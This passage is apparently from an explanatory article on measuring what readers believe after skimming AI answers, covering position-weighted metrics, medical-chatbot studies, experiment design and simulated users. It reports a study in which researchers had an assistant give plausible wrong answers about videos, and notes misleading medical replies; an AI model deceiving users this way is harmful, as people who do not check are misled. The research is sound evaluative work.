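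The choice of *L* can change which system scores higher. Sakai and Kato found that one team's systems beat another's when readers had a minute, but lost when readers had 30 seconds. The first team's answers covered more of the important information, while the second team's put the most important parts near the beginning. A company that tests its assistant only on patient readers could therefore choose the wrong version for skimmers.

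A later measure, U-measure, can also deal with people who skip around. Sakai (2018), in *U-Measure*, defines it in terms of a "trailtext", which is everything a person has read, joined together. Researchers can construct one from assumptions about how people read, or from evidence such as clicks and eye tracking. Leaving out an optional scaling factor, the score is:

$$U = \sum_{j} g_j\,\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{p_j}{L}\right)$$

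Here *g* is the importance of a piece of information, and *p* is the number of characters the person has read by the end of it.

In the refund answer, suppose assessors decide that two pieces of information matter, the 14-day rule and the exclusion of non-flexible fares, and give each an importance of 1. The rule ends at character 32, including spaces, and the exclusion at character 459. If the exclusion were the second sentence instead of the eighth, it would end at character 78. The best possible score is just under 2.

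| Patience | Exclusion in eighth sentence | Exclusion in second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 characters (about a minute in English) | 1.67 | 1.93 |
| 750 characters | 1.35 | 1.85 |
| 375 characters | 0.91 | 1.71 |

U-measure would therefore score the better arrangement higher, and the advantage grows as readers become less patient, but only if the assessors list the exclusion as important. If a traveller reads only the opening "yes", the answer still gets nearly full credit for it, even if she has a non-flexible ticket and the "yes" misleads her. When a reader misses the exclusion, the answer loses the extra credit for including it but keeps full credit for the sentence that the exclusion limits.

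### Folded text and readers who stop at different points

Kato, Pavlu and colleagues (2016), in *Two-layered Summaries for Mobile Search*, adapted U-measure to summaries with hidden sections that open when someone taps a heading. Different people open different sections, so the researchers calculated U-measure for each route through the summary and averaged the results, giving more weight to the more likely routes. They call this average M-measure.

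They also had online workers compare pairs of summaries. In more than 70% of the pairs, the workers preferred the summary with the higher M-measure. For English, agreement was highest (74.2%) when the patience parameter was 24,000 characters, 16 times the standard setting. At that setting, a sentence 1,000 characters into the text loses only about 4% of its value, so the M-measure best matched the workers' preferences when it hardly discounted later text.

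This could be a serious objection to discounting, but Kato and colleagues suggest that the workers may have been more patient than people doing real searches. The workers were also choosing the more useful summary, and a person can prefer a summary for its detail but still miss the one detail that applies to her. Their preferences are therefore a doubtful guide to how steep the discount should be.

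Sakai later proposed SWAN (Schematised Weighted Average Nugget) for conversations with chatbots. It splits the chatbot's replies into small statements, or "nuggets", scores them on a set of criteria, and averages the scores, weighted by position. The 21 suggested criteria include whether evidence supports a statement, whether a reply satisfies the user's request, and whether the system's confidence is appropriate. Because SWAN averages separate statements, it has the same difficulty with the refund answer unless one of the criteria accounts for the misleading "yes".

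*Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (2023) similarly proposes scoring an answer by multiplying each statement's usefulness by the chance that a reader gets that far, then adding up the results. The paper recommends splitting answers into statements that an assessor can judge with little or no surrounding context. That makes the judging more reliable, but an assessor who sees only "The refund does not cover non-flexible fares" can't tell that it changes the meaning of a sentence seven lines earlier in the refund answer, and may treat it as just one more useful fact.

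Sakai, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Plans for Evaluating Structured Generative Search Summaries*, come closest to scoring what each reader takes away. They treat the readers of an AI search summary as a crowd in which different people stop at different lines, and define the expected user experience as:

$$\text{XUX} = \sum_{l} \Pr(l)\,X(l)$$

Pr(*l*) is the share of readers who stop at line *l*, and *X*(*l*) is the quality of what those readers have seen. In the simplest version, readers are equally likely to stop at any line. People or AI models label each part of the summary, for example by judging whether the opening satisfies the searcher and whether the cited pages support each statement.

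A labeller who knew the rail company's rules might well mark down the opening "yes". But Sakai and colleagues assume that everyone who types the same query needs the same information, so the labeller would have to give the answer the same rating for travellers with either kind of ticket. The proposal is also still a plan, without published results.

### How many travellers the refund answer misleads

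All ten sentences of the refund answer are true, so its text-level and position-weighted scores are both 100%, whatever the weights. A strict fact-checker might reject the opening "yes" as too broad on its own, which would lower the text-level score to 90% and the position-weighted score, with the 10-to-1 weights, to 82%. But both scores would be the same whether almost none or almost all of the tickets the company sold were non-flexible.

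Suppose, as before, that 40% of the people who ask hold non-flexible fares. If askers are equally likely to stop after any of the ten sentences, as in the simplest version of XUX, 70% stop before the eighth. If the fare makes no difference to where people stop, 40% of that 70%, or 28% of all askers, hold tickets the refund doesn't cover and finish with a false belief about their own ticket after reading only true sentences.

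The same calculation works for any answer:

$$\text{expected belief error} = \sum_{k} P(k)\,e(k)$$

*P*(*k*) is the share of readers who stop after sentence *k*, and *e*(*k*) is the share of those readers whose belief is false after reading that far. In the refund example, *e*(*k*) is 0.4 for the first seven sentences and zero from the eighth onwards. Since 70% of readers stop before the eighth sentence, the share of all readers left with a false belief is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.28.

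This formula is only an illustration, and no one seems to have published a measure of belief error in this form. It has the same structure as XUX, but it replaces the quality of the reader's experience with the chance that she is wrong. This matters because *e*(*k*) depends on everything the reader has seen so far, including how one sentence qualifies another.

Each place the exclusion moves up the answer reduces the error by four percentage points. The answer would mislead 16% of askers with the exclusion in fifth place and 4% with it in second. If the first sentence includes the condition, as in "Yes if your fare is flexible, no if it isn't", the expected error is zero wherever people stop reading. The text-level score is 100% for all these versions.

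### Readers who finish without an answer

A problem with counting only false beliefs is that an answer can get a perfect score by telling people nothing. If the refund answer didn't give its conclusion until the tenth sentence, and nothing earlier settled the question, 90% of readers would stop without an answer and nobody would be misled.

One solution is to ask readers how likely they think a refund is, and score the squared difference from the truth. A reader who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who thinks the chances are even scores 0.25. In the table, readers who haven't reached an answer are assumed to think the chances are even, and everyone else is assumed to be certain.

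| Version of the answer | 40% hold non-flexible fares | 10% hold non-flexible fares |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" first, exclusion eighth | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Conclusion in the tenth sentence | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Both fare types in the first sentence | 0 | 0 |

When 40% of askers hold non-flexible fares, the original answer is worse than one that makes most people wait for a conclusion. When only 10% do, it is much better, because a quick "yes" is right for nearly everyone. The two answers are equally good when the share is about 32%. A company could make this comparison from its own sales figures, but it would also have to decide whether a mistaken "yes" harms travellers more than the squared error reflects.

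### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

The 28% figure assumes that people read in order from the top, understand what they read, and have no prior view about refunds. It also assumes that travellers with cheap tickets stop reading as early as everyone else. None of these assumptions is quite true, but the formula can show how much each one matters.

People with non-flexible fares may suspect a catch and keep reading. If only half of them stopped before the eighth sentence, the answer would mislead 20% of askers. Skimmers who jump ahead could also lower that figure. If one asker in ten skipped from the first sentence to the eighth, perhaps because the eighth was in bold, and only 60% missed it, the answer would mislead 24%. To account for such skimmers, the formula should add up reading paths instead of stopping points, as M-measure does.

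Misunderstanding has the opposite effect. Suppose a quarter of the travellers with non-flexible fares wrongly think their tickets are flexible, perhaps because the email only gives the name "Saver". The original answer would then mislead 31% of askers: the 28% who stop too early, plus 3% who read the exclusion and think it doesn't apply to them. An answer with the condition in its first sentence would now mislead 10% rather than none. Reordering the sentences couldn't reduce that, so the writer would have to add that Saver tickets are non-flexible.

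The assumption that readers are equally likely to stop after each sentence is also a guess. Measurements of how far people read could replace it and might well make the result worse, because readers of long answers spend more of their time near the beginning.

The formula also applies to only one question at a time. A missing exclusion doesn't mislead someone who wants to know when her money will arrive, but a wrong figure in the sixth sentence would if she reached it. Scoring a whole answer would require a list of the questions readers bring to it and some idea of how common each one is.

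The hardest part to estimate is *e*(*k*), what people believe after reading part of an answer. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* describes a method called EXAM that offers a simple way to start. It gives a question-answering program a generated answer, then checks how well the program does on multiple-choice questions. A developer could give the program only the first sentence of the refund answer, then the first two, and so on, asking each time whether a traveller with a Saver ticket can get her money back. But a capable program might infer that cheap tickets have exceptions when a hurried traveller wouldn't, so the developer would still have to compare its replies with those of real readers.

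## Testing what people believe after reading

The surest way to find out what people believe after using an AI is to ask them a question with a known answer. Few researchers have done this with long AI answers, and none seems to have varied only the presentation. The closest experiments tested people on medical advice, on documents they had written with an AI, and on news videos.

### Medical advice from three chatbots

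The largest of these experiments was reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario, such as a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants did up to two of the ten scenarios. For each one, they chose among five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

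Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider. Participants got credit if they named at least one condition on the list.

The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

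| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as people with a chatbot, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If about a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

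The models' exam scores would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Across scenarios, the exam scores were also largely unrelated to how well people did.

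Simulated patients were not a much better guide to how real people would do. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them and chose the right action in 57.3%. It went through each scenario ten times with each model, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model it chose the right action either every time or never. Real people varied much more. The simulated scores were weakly related to real people's choices of action and unrelated to whether real people named a relevant condition.

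### Where the right answer got lost

When people described their symptoms themselves, the models' replies included a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when the models received the full scenario. People then named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of their final answers. Of the total 60-point drop, about 26 points came between the full scenario and the models' replies, and at least 34 came between those replies and people's final answers. The split is approximate, because some people may have named a correct condition that the replies never included.

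Many people left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

When a question is incomplete, a model might fix its answer by asking for the missing details, but a better layout can't fix it. Doctors ask for such details when they take a patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis based on the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases.

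*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of AI assistants' lists of possible diagnoses, but did not test what users believed after reading them. In the study, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described real symptoms to one of five assistants built on Google's Gemini. Four of the assistants led the conversation with follow-up questions or kept it going for a minimum number of turns, and the fifth let the user lead. Judged against diagnoses that some users had received from a clinician, the lists from the first four were about 28% more accurate on average than those from the fifth.

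Breda and colleagues attribute the low scores in the British experiment largely to laypeople giving incomplete or misleading information. The figures above suggest otherwise, since more of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

Some of the models' replies were misleading. In two of the 30 conversations, a model started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the person gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single unimportant phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another, it recommended calling both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number. These are mostly errors in the text itself, which a conventional fact-check could catch.

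Bean and colleagues also describe two people who sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a bleed on the brain and got opposite advice. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign, so that detail may explain some of the difference.

Presentation is most likely to matter when a model makes a good suggestion and the person doesn't use it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were relevant, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

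Participants may not have read far enough to see the relevant condition, or it may have looked no more important than the others. They may also have read about it and not believed it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because Bean and colleagues didn't track what people read or vary how the answers looked. Putting the most dangerous possibility first, with the symptom that sets it apart, might have helped.

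### What newer models might change

The conversations and the three models date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced those three. No one seems to have repeated the whole experiment with current models and human participants.

Researchers have tested newer systems without human users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health product OpenAI launched in January 2026. The product gave insufficiently urgent advice in 52% of emergencies, for example by telling patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to get checked within a day or two. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on similar cases, presented both in an exam-like format and as messages a patient might write. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score differed by 14.7 percentage points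 between the two formats.

Neither study can show whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed. Giving the models more medical knowledge would probably not have narrowed it much in the original experiment, because they already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when tested without users. Newer models could still do better with real people if they ask more questions or make the important suggestion easier to notice.

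### Facts people missed in their own drafts

People can fail to take in facts even from a text they are about to publish. Mei and colleagues had 62 participants write announcements and similar posts with an AI, then asked them 1,187 multiple-choice questions, each about a single fact in the draft they had just submitted. Participants answered 74% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

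Participants spent an average of about 22 minutes on the task, so people who skim a chat answer for half a minute could well miss more. But someone with their own question may pay closer attention to the few facts that answer it.

Participants mostly knew when they had missed something. They answered 92% of questions correctly when they gave the highest confidence rating and 10% when they gave the lowest. But they rated their confidence four or five out of five on a third of their wrong answers, and 36 of the 62 participants made at least one such mistake. Asking people whether they had understood the text would have missed these cases.

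### When an AI was wrong about a video

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, tested what happens when people can check an AI's answer but often don't. They asked 917 people in the United States and the United Kingdom nine questions about news videos, in three rounds of three. Each answer was in one of the videos, which lasted either less than a minute or one to five minutes.

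Some people had only the videos. Others also had a chat assistant, built on Gemini 3 Flash, that could access the videos and answer questions about them. For one group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds, but in the third the researchers instructed it to give plausible wrong answers. The researchers counted a person as having watched the relevant part of a video if they had seen more than half of it.

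The table shows roughly how often people answered correctly in the groups with longer videos.

| | Watched the relevant part | Didn't watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceiving assistant | 81% | about 20% |

When the assistant was right, it helped a lot, especially people who had skipped the video. When it was wrong, people who had watched the relevant part did nearly as well as those without an assistant, while those who hadn't watched it mostly gave wrong answers. In the round where the assistant was deceptive, about 60% of the answers came from people who hadn't watched the relevant part of a longer video.

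Average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no assistant, a helpful one or a deceiving one. It fell only modestly among people who hadn't watched the relevant part. Confidence ratings would therefore have been little help in detecting that the deceiving assistant had misled people.

People chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful in other ways. The deceiving assistant had earned their trust by being right for two rounds, and was then wrong more than 90% of the time, far more often than an ordinary assistant. The 20% figure is a good measure of how vulnerable people are when they don't check, but not of how often they are misled in everyday use.

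The experiment resembles skimming in that the correct information was available to everyone, and many people never looked at it. But in the experiment, the AI's answer contained the mistake and the correct information was somewhere else, whereas the refund answer contains both the misleading "yes" and the exclusion.

### A direct test of the refund answer

A test of presentation should keep an answer's content fixed. For the refund answer, researchers could show the same ten sentences in two orders, with the exclusion either eighth or second. Including the condition in the opening sentence might work better than either order, but this would also change the wording, so it would need a separate group of readers.

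A computer would then randomly assign each participant one of the orders and a ticket, with 40% holding a non-flexible Saver fare. Participants would see their ticket in a confirmation email, which they could reopen at any time.

Participants should read as they normally would, on their own phones or computers, with no minimum time and no instruction to read carefully. The refund question could be one of several small errands, such as finding a train and choosing a seat, so people don't guess that a test is coming. The answer should disappear before the test question appears, or people will search it for the right sentence. Bean's participants could see their questions the whole time, which suits a test of problem-solving but not one of skimming.

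The main question would be "How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that you would get your money back if you asked today?" Researchers should ask this before any other question about the answer. A question such as "Which fares does the refund not cover?" reveals that some fares are excluded, so it should come later, to test what readers took in.

Researchers can score the replies with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared error from the earlier comparison of answer orders, averaged over everyone:

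$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability a person gives that she would get the refund, and *o* is 1 if she would get it and 0 if she wouldn't. Lower scores are better. A traveller with a Saver ticket wouldn't get the refund, so she scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if she puts her chances at 90%, and 0.04 if she puts them at 20%.

People get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks a refund is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she answers 70%, and 0.30 if she rounds up to 100%. This makes the score a suitable basis for small bonuses, although a bonus might make people read more carefully than usual. Unlike the calibration gap, the Brier score doesn't require access to the model's own probabilities.

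Researchers should also report results separately for each type of ticket, because an average score can hide differences between them. For example, an answer that made everyone doubtful would help people with Saver tickets but harm people with flexible ones.

Finally, a control group should see the ticket and the question but no answer. In the video experiment, about half of the people who had no assistant and didn't see the relevant part still answered correctly, perhaps because they had followed the news. Without such a group, researchers might credit an AI answer with knowledge that people already had.

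The control group can also show whether an answer makes people's beliefs less accurate. If people without an answer all say 50%, they will score slightly better than the 0.28 calculated earlier for the original refund answer.

Bean's control group could use any source, so it showed whether a chatbot was better than what people would otherwise have used. A company needs that comparison when deciding whether to launch an assistant, but to choose between two layouts, it mainly needs to compare the layouts with each other.

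### Why the test must include people who skim

Many experiments make participants spend a minimum time on a text, and many exclude people who fail an attention check, such as a question that tells them to select a particular option. Both practices can hide the effect of presentation, because the order of sentences matters most to people who don't read all of them.

In the stopping-point example, moving the exclusion from the eighth sentence to the second cut the share of people misled from 28% to 4%. If a 90-second minimum reading time cut the share who stopped before the eighth sentence from 70% to 10%, the original order would mislead only 4%, and moving the exclusion could lower that by at most four points. The researchers might wrongly conclude that order hardly matters, because the minimum had stopped most people from skimming.

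Excluding participants who fail attention checks can make a bad layout look less misleading, because it removes skimmers from the sample. If 300 of 1,000 participants skim, and the layout misleads 40% of the skimmers and nobody else, it misleads 12% of the whole sample. If 180 of the skimmers fail an attention check and the researchers remove them, the layout misleads 48 of the remaining 820 participants, or 5.9%.

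Excluding people after they have seen the answer can also bias the comparison. If a long, dense version bores readers and more of them fail the check as a result, its group will lose more skimmers, and the version will look better than it is.

Researchers need to remove bots and people who answer at random. They can do this with a simple task before random assignment, then keep everyone who passes, however little they read afterwards. They could also report the results with and without people who spent only a few seconds on the AI answer.

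### How many people the test needs

Small effects require large samples. For a question with right and wrong answers, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people in each group who answer the question correctly. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. In Bean's experiment, about 43% of people chose the right action, which is a reasonable starting point for a hard question.

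| Improvement from 43% | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | about 390 |
| 5 percentage points | about 1,550 |
| 2 percentage points | about 9,700 |

By the same formula, Bean's study, with 600 responses per group, could reliably detect only differences of about eight points or more. It found that chatbot users and the control group chose equally well, but the real difference could still be several points in either direction.

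Researchers would need fewer participants if each one read several AI answers on different subjects. But after the first test question, participants will expect another and read more carefully, so their replies about the first answer are probably the best evidence on skimming.

A large sample of readers also can't make up for testing only one answer. The refund answer might be unusually sensitive to order because it has one crucial exception. To draw conclusions about AI answers in general, researchers would need to test dozens of answers with different kinds of qualification and check whether the effect holds for most of them.

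### Scroll logs and mouse movements

A company already knows a lot about what its users do on a page, so it might try to infer what they took in. Mei and colleagues built TraceMind, a system that tracks where each fact appears on the screen and combines nearby mouse movements with clicks, copying and edits. Given one fact that a participant had recognised and one that someone had missed, it would rate the recognised fact as more likely to have been taken in about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

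More ordinary measures, such as how long a fact was on the screen and how much people scrolled and clicked, achieved only 62%. A model that used no behavioural data, only the wording of the fact, its position in the draft and similar details, achieved 65%. TraceMind's advantage seems to come from signs that people had worked with a fact. For example, people recognised 79% of the AI's facts they had revised repeatedly, compared with 68% of those they had left alone.

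Readers rarely edit chat answers, and those on phones don't have a mouse pointer. All of Mei's participants used an external mouse. TraceMind would probably be less accurate for people reading chat answers on a phone, and it predicts uptake rather than belief.

Scroll logs are more useful for establishing what someone didn't read. If the eighth sentence never appeared on a traveller's screen, she can't have read it there. A company could use its logs to find the minimum number of people who missed an exclusion, then test a sample of the others to estimate how many took it in.

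### Language models as simulated readers

Simulated readers would cost even less, and a developer could use them to test thousands of answers overnight. But Bean's simulated patients did better than real people, and other researchers have found similar problems with simulated users in customer service and other tasks.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely frustrated or unclear, which made AI agents look more successful than they were with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulations underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Developers therefore can't correct simulated scores by subtracting a fixed amount from each one.

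Training an assistant with a simulated user can also fail to help real users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), an assistant trained with a language model playing the user earned higher scores from that model. When people compared it with the untrained version, it won only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance.

Checking the simulator first may not be enough. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user altered to give one AI agent more favourable feedback. The alteration changed the agents' scores and rankings, but four existing sets of tests for simulators failed to detect it.

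A simulated skimmer might be easier to build than the simulated users tested in these studies, who hold conversations, because a developer can control exactly how much of the answer the skimmer sees. But the developer still needs data from people on how far they read and what they infer from what they read. Simulated readers might be good enough to find the worst of 50 drafts, so the developer could discard those and test the remaining few on people.

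### Cost, privacy and disputed answers

Testing people is expensive compared with running a program. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25. At that rate, three groups of 1,550 people would cost about £10,500, plus fees and the researchers' time. This is a lot for a student project but very little for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The University of Oxford (2026), where Bean works, compares such testing to clinical trials of new medicines before release.

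An assistant writes new answers all the time, so a company could not test them all this way. It could instead test general rules, such as putting an exclusion in the first two sentences, and use software to check whether its answers follow them. It would have to repeat the tests occasionally, because reading habits may change as people get used to AI.

Privacy is a more serious problem for logs than for experiments. Mei and colleagues warn that mouse and keyboard traces can reveal sensitive content and behaviour. They recommend collecting as little data as possible, processing it on the user's device where feasible, and letting people control what the system keeps. An experiment with volunteers and invented tickets avoids most of these privacy risks. It is less realistic because nobody loses real money, but a company could check the main result with a short survey of customers who agree to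 take part.

Researchers can also find it hard to decide which belief is correct. Three doctors can agree on what to do about a sudden headache, but people who study diet or economic policy often disagree about what the evidence shows. Researchers could start with questions that have clear answers, such as whether a ticket is refundable, since presentation can mislead people about these too.

For disputed subjects, researchers could compare skimmers with people who read the whole answer carefully. If careful readers conclude that the evidence on a diet is mixed and skimmers conclude that the diet works, the presentation has changed the message, whether or not the diet works. This comparison can't show whether the answer is accurate, so someone would still have to check the text.
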